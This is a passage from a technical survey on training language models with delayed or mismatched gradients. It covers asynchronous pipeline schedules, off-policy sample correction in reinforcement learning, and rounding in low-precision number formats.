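A synchronous pipeline with P stages and M micro-batches per batch keeps each stage busy for a fraction M/(M + P − 1) of the time. With 16 stages and 32 micro-batches, that is 68%, so a schedule without idle time could be up to 47% faster. More elaborate synchronous schedules leave less to gain. For DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek used for its V3 model, Zmushko and colleagues put the possible gain at 15% to 22% with the same number of stages and micro-batches.

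Harlap, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *PipeDream*, removed the bubbles by letting every stage alternate between a forward pass for one batch and a backward pass for an earlier one. A stage updates its own weights as soon as a backward pass ends. In their example with four stages, batch 5 meets these weights:

| Stage | Latest update before the forward pass | Further updates before the backward pass | Delay |
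|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Batch 1 | Batches 2, 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Batch 2 | Batches 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 3 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | 1 |
| 4 | Batch 4 | None | 0 |

In general, stage i has a delay of P − i updates, so the earliest layers receive the oldest gradients.

### Why stages keep old weights

A stage uses its weights twice for each batch, once to compute its output and once to pass the error signal back. If the weights change in between, the gradient can be wrong for both the old and the new weights. Suppose an early stage multiplies its input by a, a middle stage multiplies by b, and the last stage takes half the square of the result as the loss. For an input of 1, the gradient for a is ab × b, where ab comes from the forward pass and the last b from the backward pass. Let a be 1 and let b change from 0.1 to −0.1 between the two passes. Using either value of b for both passes gives a gradient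 of 0.01, but using the old value for the forward pass and the new one for the backward pass gives 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01, which has the wrong sign.

In PipeDream, each stage saves the weights it used in a batch's forward pass and loads them again for that batch's backward pass, a technique called weight stashing. This gives an exact batch gradient, but for a model whose stages use weights of different ages. Harlap and colleagues also tried giving all stages weights of the same age, which made a negligible difference. Stashing takes extra memory because, in a pipeline of P stages, the first stage may have to hold P versions of its weights.

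PipeMare (Yang and colleagues) doesn't store copies of old weights, so the forward and backward passes use different weights. To limit the effect on training, it initially divides each stage's learning rate by that stage's delay, then gradually phases out this reduction. It also estimates the old weights from how fast the weights have been changing. On ResNet and Transformer models, it came close to the quality of synchronous training with up to 2.7 times less memory or 4.3 times higher utilisation.

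### What uneven delays cost

Language models proved harder. Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization*, trained a model with 134 million parameters in eight stages and measured its perplexity on three datasets:

| Schedule | Optimiser | WikiText | BookCorpus | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | AdamW | 30.63 | 42.39 | 65.17 |
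| PipeDream | AdamW | 99.48 | 52.98 | 224.30 |
| PipeMare | AdamW | 71.38 | 76.93 | 239.13 |
| PipeDream | NAdam, momentum 0.99 | 27.72 | 39.85 | 62.86 |
| PipeDream without stashing | NAdam, adjusted for each stage | 29.90 | 42.61 | 108.20 |

NAdam is Adam with Nesterov momentum, which looks ahead along the model's recent movement. Ajanthan and colleagues argue that this look-ahead makes up for part of the delay, because a model that moves smoothly will soon be further along the same path. For convex, smooth losses with exact, bounded gradients and a fixed delay, they prove that the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

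In one comparison, a delayed run using NAdam beat a synchronous run using AdamW, so the two runs differed in optimiser as well as delay. When Zmushko and colleagues later used NAdam for both runs, delay raised the loss by about 0.04.

Delayed gradients slow training more in deeper pipelines. In *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation*, Jung, Shin and Lee (2026) split the same model into more and more stages, and training slowed by a factor of up to 5.81. With 32 stages, the best earlier method in their comparison needed 4.24 times as many steps as with a single stage.

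They blame Adam's separate rescaling of each parameter, which works well if each steep direction of the loss belongs to a single parameter. If a steep direction combines several parameters, Adam tends to oscillate along it, and an update that arrives a few steps late may point the wrong way. Their bound for delayed Adam multiplies the delay by a constant that locally equals the sum of the absolute values of the loss's second derivatives, including mixed ones. For two parameters with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, this sum is 1.01 if the directions match the parameters and 2 if they lie at 45 degrees. The bound also multiplies the delay by the number of parameters, so it can help explain why delay tends to do more harm when the directions are misaligned, but it can't predict a slowdown.

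Basis rotation, a remedy for delayed gradients, turns the gradient G of each weight matrix into UᵀGV, applies Adam's rescaling in these rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. The rotations U and V come from running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which approximate the main directions of curvature. With 32 pipeline stages, basis rotation reduced the slowdown from 4.24 to 1.27. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it needed 81.7% fewer steps than the best earlier asynchronous method, though part of that gain may come from rotation also helping when gradients aren't delayed.

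A theorem by Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Demystifying Pipeline Parallelism*, also predicts trouble for deep pipelines. Counting each stage's update separately, they find that the oldest weights in PipeDream are about P² − P/2 updates old, or 248 for 16 stages. The delay term in their bound grows with the square of this number, so doubling the stages multiplies the term by about 16 for a given number of stage updates and a fixed learning rate. The theorem covers plain SGD with bounded gradients and assumes random choices of stage and batch instead of PipeDream's fixed schedule. On a quadratic loss, the random version and the real schedule behaved almost identically.

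### One step of delay for every stage

PipeDream-2BW makes the delay uniform. Narayanan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Pipeline-Parallel DNN Training*, let each stage add up the gradients of at least P micro-batches before it updates its weights. Micro-batches already in the pipeline finish with the old weights, so each stage needs only two versions. With four micro-batches per batch, micro-batches 1 to 8 all use the initial weights x₀, and 9 to 12 use x₁. The gradient from micro-batches 5 to 8 is therefore one update old when it changes x₁ into x₂. For plain SGD, the rule is

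xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ∇f(xₜ₋₁).

These gradients are delayed by at least as many training examples as PipeDream's, because the pipeline is just as long, but the model makes fewer updates during that delay. By the stability limit in the previous section, a one-step delay halves the largest safe learning rate, while the 15-step delay at the first of 16 PipeDream stages divides it by about 20.

Narayanan and colleagues found that delayed gradients did little harm. A GPT model with 355 million parameters, trained with Adam, reached a perplexity of 19.56 with the delay and 19.28 without. Even so, the run without delay needed 20% fewer steps to match the delayed one. They used a learning rate of 0.0001, a twentieth of the rate that Zmushko and colleagues later found best for AdamW on a model of similar size. The lower rate probably explains why the delay did much more damage in the later experiments.

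### Ten optimisers with the same delay

Zmushko and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the peak learning rate and the specific settings of each optimiser, and compared runs with and without delay at identical settings. For each optimiser, they report the settings with the lowest delayed loss among those that also worked nearly optimally without delay. These are the validation losses for the larger model, including a correction explained below:

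| Optimiser | No delay | One-step delay | Increase | Delay with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 0.010 | 2.653 |
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 0.012 | 2.583 |
| NorMuon | 2.574 | 2.588 | 0.014 | 2.579 |
| AdaMuon | 2.579 | 2.596 | 0.017 | 2.588 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 0.027 | 2.590 |
| MARS-M | 2.578 | 2.607 | 0.029 | Not reported |
| Lion | 2.624 | 2.654 | 0.030 | 2.642 |
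| NAdam | 2.651 | 2.694 | 0.043 | 2.703 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 0.278 | 2.640 |
| MARS | 2.615 | 2.897 | 0.282 | 2.657 |

A loss increase of 0.278 raises perplexity by 32%, and an increase of 0.012 raises it by 1.2%. Repeated runs of the smaller model differed by only about 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the difference between AdamW and Muon, but it might explain the order of Adan and Muon. Muon is a better choice than Adan because its loss is much lower with or without delay.

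Higher momentum generally reduced the damage. These optimisers average gradients by the rule m ← βm + (1 − β)g, so a higher β gives the newest gradient less weight. Zmushko and colleagues hypothesise that training then relies more on accumulated history and less on a single outdated gradient, but they say they have no complete explanation. The ages of the gradients fit this hypothesis. The delay raises the average age of the gradients in m from 9 steps to 10 at β = 0.9, and from 49 to 50 at β = 0.98, Adan's default.

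AdamW follows this pattern less closely. In a separate test on the smaller model, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 increased its loss with delayed gradients from 3.158 to 3.227, and β = 0.99 worsened its performance even without delay.

For SGD, momentum instead made delay more harmful, as the previous section described. This is probably because ordinary SGD momentum lacks the factor 1 − β, so a higher β also means longer steps. When Ajanthan and colleagues removed this factor from NAdam, the distance between old and current weights at the first stage grew about tenfold.

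Smaller batches also shrink the gap between delayed and synchronous loss, in some cases almost to zero. Delay matters less when gradients are noisier, as in the theory of asynchronous SGD. But very small batches also worsen synchronous training and can leave the hardware underused. Even with the best combination of batch size and learning rate, delayed AdamW on the smaller model stayed more than 0.06 above its best synchronous loss, compared with about 0.01 for Muon. With large batches, the gap exceeded 0.1 even for optimisers that otherwise tolerated delay well.

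It is still unclear why delay harms AdamW so much. SOAP applies Adam-like rescaling in a rotated basis and lost only 0.027, which supports Jung and colleagues' explanation. They also argue that delayed Adam updates stop matching the updates that fresh gradients would have produced, but Zmushko and colleagues measured this mismatch and found it no larger for AdamW than for Muon. In Zmushko and colleagues' tests, delaying only AdamW's average of the gradients did about as much damage as also delaying its average of the squared gradients.

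### Repairing the previous step

Zmushko and colleagues derive their correction from the update that training should have made one step earlier. Let uₜ be the complete update, including the learning rate, that the optimiser computes from the gradient at xₜ. With a delay of one step, training follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ₋₁.

One step earlier, it subtracted uₜ₋₂ from xₜ₋₁, although the right update at that point was uₜ₋₁, which was not yet available. Now that it is, training can add uₜ₋₂ back and subtract uₜ₋₁ in its place. The ordinary delayed step subtracts uₜ₋₁ once more, so the result is

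xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂.

This correction resembles error feedback, but it compensates for an outdated update rather than a compressed one. If the last two updates were 1.0 and then 0.9, the corrected step is 0.8, which continues the trend. The correction works well when updates change steadily but overshoots when they fluctuate. For plain gradient descent on λx²/2, it lowers the largest stable value of γλ from 1 to about 0.62.

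In the table above, the correction removes 90% of the increase in loss that delay causes for AdamW, 71% for Muon and 67% for SOAP. Delay still raises corrected AdamW's loss by 0.028, more than twice as much as it raises Muon's without correction. The correction increases NAdam's loss by 0.009 and Adan's by 0.002. Both optimizers already look ahead through Nesterov momentum, which may leave less error to correct. The result for Lion is uncertain. In repeated runs on the smaller model, its corrected loss averaged 0.040 above synchronous training, compared with 0.024 without correction in the main comparison.

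Applying the same formula to raw gradients before they reach the optimiser made training diverge, and Zmushko and colleagues did not investigate why. For SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate, the two versions would be identical because every operation is linear, so the difference must come from nonlinear steps such as rescaling or clipping.

*Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delay Compensation* (2016) also corrects the gradients. It uses a Taylor expansion to estimate the current gradient as the old gradient plus the curvature times the distance the model has moved since. The version Zmushko and colleagues tested replaces the curvature with squared gradient entries multiplied by a constant λ. In their runs, gradient entries were around 10⁻⁵ and parameter changes around 10⁻³, so the correction was about λ × 10⁻¹³. At λ = 10⁶, this is only 1% of the gradient, and the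 loss did not change noticeably. Larger values, up to 10⁸, made the loss worse. Ajanthan and colleagues also found Taylor-based correction less effective than Nesterov momentum alone.

Neither a good optimiser nor the correction fully makes up for uneven delays. With the original PipeDream schedule and four stages, the smaller model matched synchronous training when trained with Muon, high momentum and the correction (2.840 against 2.841). With 16 stages, the best combination was more than 0.03 worse than synchronous training.

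### The run with 10 billion parameters

For their largest test, Zmushko and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, of which about 0.65 billion are active for each token. They trained it with Muon on 200 billion tokens, in batches of 4 million. The final validation loss was 1.906 with synchronous training, 1.911 with a one-step delay and 1.906 with the delay and the correction, all with the same hyperparameters. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 59.2% for the synchronous model and 58.8% for the corrected one. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where the synchronous model scored 59.0% and the corrected one 56.7%.

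In a smaller mixture-of-experts model, with 2 billion parameters, the gap stayed about the same between 50 and 200 billion tokens, so there was no sign that the damage grows in longer runs. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, however, so this was a short test. The extra weights and the correction took less than 1.5 GB per GPU. The time savings are estimates from the schedules, not measurements.

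### A theorem for delayed Muon

Zmushko and colleagues also prove that delayed Muon with weight decay reduces the loss gap by a fixed fraction per step, down to a remainder that depends on noise, curvature and step size. They assume:

- unbiased gradients whose noise has limited variance;
- a loss that is L-smooth in norms suited to Muon;
- weight decay weak enough not to keep the weights from reaching the minimum;
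- star convexity, which means that on the straight line from any point x to the minimum x*, the loss never rises above a straight line between its two end values: f(αx* + (1 − α)x) ≤ αf(x*) + (1 − α)f(x) for α between 0 and 1.

Neural networks generally violate the last condition, star convexity. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so swapping them at one minimum gives another. Star convexity would require every point on the line between these two minima to be a minimum too. But at the midpoint the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and is generally not at a minimum. The theorem also assumes exact orthogonalisation.

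A second theorem drops star convexity and weight decay but limits only the size of the gradient. For a delay of one step, the smallest expected gradient norm in T steps is at most

F/(γT) + 2ρσ/((1 − β)T) + 2√(2(1 − β)) × √(ρ²σ² + 2L²γ²) + 7Lγ/2 + 2Lγ/(1 − β),

where F is the initial loss gap, σ² limits the noise variance and ρ is the square root of the weight matrix's smaller dimension. The delay appears only as 2L²γ² under the root. The proof has a gap here, because it adds up the errors caused by delay as if they were independent noise, although they can all point the same way. Allowing for this, the delay adds up to about 3Lγ. That is still small beside the last term, which comes from the lag of the momentum average and equals 40Lγ at β = 0.95.

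The bound for the corrected method is weaker, and its last term is six times as large. The theory therefore guarantees that corrected training can converge, but only experiments provide evidence that the correction improves on ordinary delayed training.

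## Outdated and mismatched samples in reinforcement learning of language models

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model generates its own training data, so samples from an older copy shift the average gradient even when the training machines use the current parameters. Importance weights can remove this bias, but for long answers they add so much variance that engineers usually cap the weights and accept some bias.

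### Two sources of mismatch

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, often on tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems and code. The model generates several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and an answer can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If all machines alternate between generating and training, they have to wait for the longest answer in each batch before they can train.

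Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time on separate groups of machines. *AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assigns three-quarters of the processors to generation. When new parameters arrive, these processors interrupt their unfinished answers, load the parameters and continue. The answers therefore come from older versions of the model than the one in training, and the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions. The delay is now the number of updates between the version that generated a token and the version trained on it.

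Some mismatch remains even without delay, because generation and training use different software. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM, a program for fast generation, and FSDP, a tool for training, gave clearly different probabilities with identical parameters. For some tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0. A lower learning rate keeps old and new versions of the model closer together, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between the two programs.

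### The policy gradient and its bias

Let π(y) be the probability that the current model gives answer y to a problem, and R(y) the answer's score. Training tries to increase the expected score J = Σ π(y)R(y). Since ∇π = π∇log π, its gradient is

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y).

This is the average of R(y)∇log π(y) over answers from the current model, so sampling answers and averaging gives an unbiased estimate. If the answers come from a different model μ, the average has μ(y) in place of π(y), and the bias is

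Σ (μ(y) − π(y)) R(y) ∇log π(y).

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A with a score of 1 and B with a score of 0. A single number, the logit, determines the probability that the current model chooses A, which is 0.8. Raising the logit increases the log-probability of A at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the true gradient is 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the answers came from an older model that chose A half the time, the estimate would average 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10.

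Importance weighting multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). For A this weight is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.16, as it should be. The larger weight also makes single estimates vary more. Capping it at 1.2 reduces the variance, but the average falls to 0.12. Which estimate has the lowest expected squared error depends on the number of answers:

| Weight of A | Average | Variance per answer | Error, 1 answer | Error, 4 answers | Error, 16 answers |
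|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0136 | 0.0061 | 0.0042 |
| 1.2 (capped) | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0160 | 0.0052 | 0.0025 |
| 1.6 (exact) | 0.16 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |

In this example the bias only shrinks the gradient, which a higher learning rate could compensate for, but bias can also reverse the gradient's sign. If B scored 0.5 instead of 0, the true gradient would be 0.08, but the uncorrected estimate would average −0.10, and training would make the better answer less likely. With weights capped at 1.2, the estimate would average 0.04, which is still too small but has the right sign.

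Most methods also subtract a baseline from the scores. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, generates a group of answers to each problem and subtracts the group's average score. The old model's answers have an average score of 0.75. Subtracting this baseline changes the uncorrected estimate to 0.125, which has the right sign but is more than 1.5 times the true gradient.

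### Weights for tokens and for whole answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's exact weight is the product of its tokens' ratios π/μ. Many systems instead weight each token's gradient by that token's own ratio, which leaves some bias.

Suppose an answer has two tokens and scores 1 only if both are right. The current model gets each token right with probability 0.8, and the old model with probability 0.5. The true gradient for the first token's logit is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Both tokens are right in a quarter of the old model's answers, so the per-token weight, 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, gives 0.25 × 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.08. This estimate is too low because the weight corrects for the first token's probability but not the second's. The whole-answer weight, 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, corrects for both and gives 0.25 × 2.56 × 0.2 = 0.128.

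In general, the per-token weight leaves out the ratios of all the other tokens. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, describe the per-token objective as a first-order approximation to the true one, accurate only if the two models are close. They split each token's ratio into two factors, one for the difference between the two programs and one for the delay, and both must stay near 1 for the approximation to hold.

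Whole-answer weights are exact but vary enormously when answers are long. Suppose each token is a choice between two words, each with a probability of 50% under the old model, and that the current model's probabilities are 52% and 48%. The average weight is 1 for any length, but the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.0016 per token, reaching about 5 after 1,000 tokens and nearly 9 million after 10,000.

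Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this problem by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w are the weights in a batch. Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to 1.4, because one answer provides most of the gradient. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size of a large batch would be about a fifth of its actual size.

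Engineers limit the variance by capping large weights (truncation) or discarding answers whose weight exceeds a limit (masking), but both methods bring back some bias.

### Training on older answers

Fu and colleagues tested how old the answers can be. Their method builds on PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value under a reference model. The reference is normally the model that generated the answer, but staying close to an old model limits how much the current one can improve. They therefore use the model from just before each training step as the reference, and correct for the older generating model with an importance weight.

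They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with and without this change. The scores are percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and on the easier MATH-500:

| Maximum delay, in training steps | AIME, standard PPO | AIME, corrected | MATH-500, standard PPO | MATH-500, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
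| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

Standard PPO did worse at a limit of 4 than at 8 or 16, so chance probably played a part in that run. With the correction, a limit of up to 8 steps lowered scores by at most one point on these two tests. Each step contains several updates, so the delay can be longer when counted in updates. In a separate comparison, asynchronous training of the same model reached about the same AIME score in 14.8 hours instead of 41.0. Asynchronous training of a model with 32 billion parameters on coding problems, with a limit of 4, took 31.1 hours instead of 51.1.

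In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) also replace the model's parameters partway through answers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 128 GPUs, with importance weights capped at 5. They also simulated conventional training, which generates enough answers for G updates before making any of them. With G = 8 and G = 16, conventional training made the same progress per answer as PipelineRL. At G = 32 it was slower and less stable, and at G = 64 it diverged. PipelineRL reached the same scores as the G = 32 run in about half the time, although the conventional system's speed was an estimate.

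PipelineRL's oldest tokens were about 50 updates old, more than in any of the conventional runs, yet its effective sample size was similar to that of G = 8. Only the early tokens of long answers are that old, since later tokens come from newer parameters. The maximum delay is therefore a poor measure of how much the answers differ from those of the current model.

### When the two programs disagree

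Yao and colleagues correct for the difference between the programs with a truncated importance weight, which is the ratio of the training program's probability to the generation program's, capped at a maximum value. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilises training even when the generation program rounds its numbers coarsely.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested several corrections on 1,460 maths problems. They chose problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% on them. They ran the tests in two training frameworks:

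| Method | Number format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction for the mismatch | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| Truncated per-token weights | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| Masked whole-answer weights | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Exact whole-answer weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable and fast |

The BF16 results show the trade-off between bias and variance. Methods with more bias learned quickly at first and then collapsed, while masked whole-answer weights kept training stable but slowed it down. FP16, which is more precise than BF16 but covers a narrower range of values, reduced the mismatch by a factor of about 24, leaving so little to correct that the choice of method hardly mattered.

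Weighted training improves the model as the training program computes it, but users receive answers from the generation program. Reducing the mismatch also brings the two programs' results closer together, which weights can't do. On AIME 2024, the FP16 model scored 39% and the best BF16 model 34%. Qi and colleagues caution that FP16's narrow range could cause difficulties in extremely large models.

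### Routing replay in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the experts for each token. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token's probability can jump. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposes rollout routing replay (R3), which records the experts used by the generation program and reuses them in the training program. A related method, R2, replays the experts that the training program itself picks with the old parameters. This prevents routing changes caused by parameter updates, but not those caused by differences between the two programs.

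Replay makes the probabilities easier to compare but adds its own bias. The gradient is computed for a model with fixed routes, while the real model's routes depend on its current parameters. R2 avoids this bias in the first update on a new batch, when the old and current parameters are still the same.

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured the effect on a model with 30 billion parameters. They generated answers in an 8-bit format and trained in BF16, which makes the mismatch large. To create delay, they divided each batch of answers into N parts and made one update with each:

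- With N = 1, importance weights alone worked best. Training collapsed quickly without them, and R3 brought no improvement.
- With N = 2, training needed both clipping (ignoring tokens whose probability has already changed too much) and replay. R2 did better than R3.
- With N = 4 and N = 8, R3 did better, and R2 could not keep training stable.

They suggest that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the delay is short and that the reverse holds when it is long. Their result for N = 1 contradicts the original R3 experiments, which found a benefit. Those experiments lasted at most 180 steps and used BF16 for generation, so the mismatch was smaller.

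Recorded routes also become outdated as the router changes. *PR2* (2026) derives a bound on the resulting gradient error and tries to predict how the router will change over the next few updates.

### How much delay training tolerates

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the delay and the learning rate together. They used standard GRPO without extra corrections, and sent new parameters to the generating machines every S updates. Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave identical results. The table shows the number of updates before the score collapsed:

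| S | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when S times the learning rate was at most 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the delay therefore halves the largest safe learning rate, roughly as in supervised training with a long fixed delay. Among the runs that collapsed, the time until collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled that time. A run that is still improving may therefore collapse later. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when they sent out new parameters, and they ran most settings once, so the exact agreement in the table is partly due to coarse measurement.

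The limit also depends heavily on the method. Piché and colleagues' conventional run with G = 32 used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, giving a product ten times the level at which the Llama models collapsed. It was slower and less stable than the others but didn't diverge within 1,000 updates. Its capped weights and large batches may explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues found that the effective sample size can be used as a warning, because it fell before the score did in a run with a delay of 10 updates and whole-answer weights capped at 8. Their method multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio between the effective sample size and its value without delay, so the learning rate halves if the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that value. They also choose the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient. Together, these changes kept training stable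 at delays of up to 128 updates. On a task in which the model used tools over many turns, training with a delay of two updates matched the best synchronous result in about 42 hours, compared with 105 hours for synchronous training.

Old answers can remain useful even when standard training fails on them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that GRPO's usual clipping range for the probability ratio, 0.8 to 1.2, suppresses much of what old answers could contribute. Widening the range to between 0 and 5 restored fast learning at first but allowed destabilising updates. These updates began with tokens that came from below-average answers and had already become much less likely under the current model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, instead narrow the range where the mismatch is largest and report more stable training of a 30-billion-parameter model.

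### What the convergence theorems cover

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, prove a bound similar to the one for biased SGD. After N updates with learning rate γ,

average of E‖∇J‖² ≤ 2TF/(γN) + T²(γK × average of E‖g‖² + average of E‖b‖²).

F is the gap between the best possible and the initial expected score, T is the maximum answer length, and K is a constant. The vector g is the gradient estimate, and b is its bias, both divided by T. The bias term has no factor of the learning rate γ, so lowering γ shrinks this term only to the extent that it reduces the bias.

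Exact weights make b zero but can make g extremely large. Capping the weights limits g however long the delay is, so the delay affects the bound only through the bias that capping causes. Standard GRPO does not limit g this way, because its clipping does not cap large weights on below-average answers.

To reduce the bias, He and colleagues cap the average weight of each group of answers instead of individual weights. Suppose four answers have weights of 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.4, and the cap is 1.2. Masking would discard the last answer, but the average is 1.1, so their method leaves the weights unchanged. If the average were 1.5, the method would multiply all four weights by 0.8 to bring the average down to the cap. Exact weights average 1 over all possible answers, so a large group rarely exceeds the cap. For a given pair of models, the bias therefore vanishes as groups grow, while the bias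 from capping answers individually can remain. In experiments with Qwen3 models and long delays, the group method did better than the other stable methods.

*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) proves that per-token weights can also lead to the right result. Its method adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and each token's gradient accounts for the penalties of all later tokens. Answers from old models can then change the direction of an update but not the point to which training converges. The theorem assumes exact average updates, a sufficiently flexible model, and old models that could have produced every relevant answer.

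Song and colleagues prove that, near a given model, the bias caused by delay is at most proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last synchronisation. They found the boundary between stable and collapsing runs experimentally. They explain it with a simplified model in which the bias keeps pushing the parameters in the same direction, but they assume this feedback instead of deriving it.

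He and colleagues' theorem covers plain gradient steps, not AdamW, and it excludes systems that discard answers for being too old. Real systems use such filters. For example, *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a large training run that dropped any answer whose parts came from too many versions of the model.

Dropping old answers can distort the data, as discarding late gradients can in asynchronous SGD. Difficult problems tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to be old. *DORA* (2026) reports that 58.9% of answers with no delay were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. The older answers were also 47% longer at the median. Among problems of similar difficulty, the accuracy gap was below 0.6 points, so age itself did not make the answers worse. A strict age limit would therefore mainly remove answers to hard problems.

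*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while the model generates an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits for training. It introduces a filter that bases the number of answers it rejects on the number waiting. On maths problems, models trained asynchronously did better with the filter than without it, and the filter preserved most of the speed advantage of asynchronous training.

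## Rounding errors in low-precision training

Rounding can bias a gradient even on a single machine that always uses the current model. Engineers accept this risk because arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits is faster and uses less memory. Most rounding errors are tiny and go in both directions, but in one well-documented case, errors of less than half a percent consistently went in the same direction and ruined a training run. With only 4 bits per number, leading methods randomly round gradients up or down so that the results are correct on average, though at least one biased scheme has also worked well.

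### From BF16 to 4 bits

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a power of two, and the fraction selects one of the evenly spaced values between that power and the next. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. BF16 also has 8 exponent bits, so it covers the same range, but it has only 7 fraction bits. It can therefore represent 128 values from 1 to just below 2, 128 from 2 to just below 4, and so on. Neighbouring values are up to 0.8% apart, so rounding to the nearest one changes a number by at most about 0.4%.

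FP8 is much coarser, and the 4-bit format FP4 has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use these values but combine them with different scale factors:

| Format | Bit patterns per number | Values from 1 to just below 2 | Largest value before scaling | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 65,536 | 128 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | None |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 256 | 8 | 448 | Varies by method |
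| MXFP4 | 16 | 2 | 6 | A power of two for every 32 numbers |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 2 | 6 | An FP8 number for every 16 numbers, and an FP32 number for the whole tensor |

The scale stretches or shrinks each block of numbers to fit between −6 and 6. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so the fit is often poor. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, the ideal scale is about 0.52, but the nearest powers of two are 0.5 and 1. A scale of 0.5 would turn 3.1 into 6.2, which is too large, so software usually picks 1, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, found that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 36% more training tokens in MXFP4 to reach the same loss as in NVFP4. On the company's GB200 chips, matrix multiplication in either 4-bit format can run twice as fast as in FP8 and four times as fast as in BF16.

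### Rounding to nearest and rounding at random

Suppose a format can store only whole numbers. Rounding to nearest always turns 0.3 into 0. Stochastic rounding, which QSGD applies to messages between workers, rounds it up to 1 with probability 0.3 and down to 0 with probability 0.7, so the average is 0.3. *TetraJet-v2* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026), a method for 4-bit training, implements stochastic rounding by adding random noise before rounding to nearest. In this example, the noise would lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the result would be 1 whenever the noise is above 0.2.

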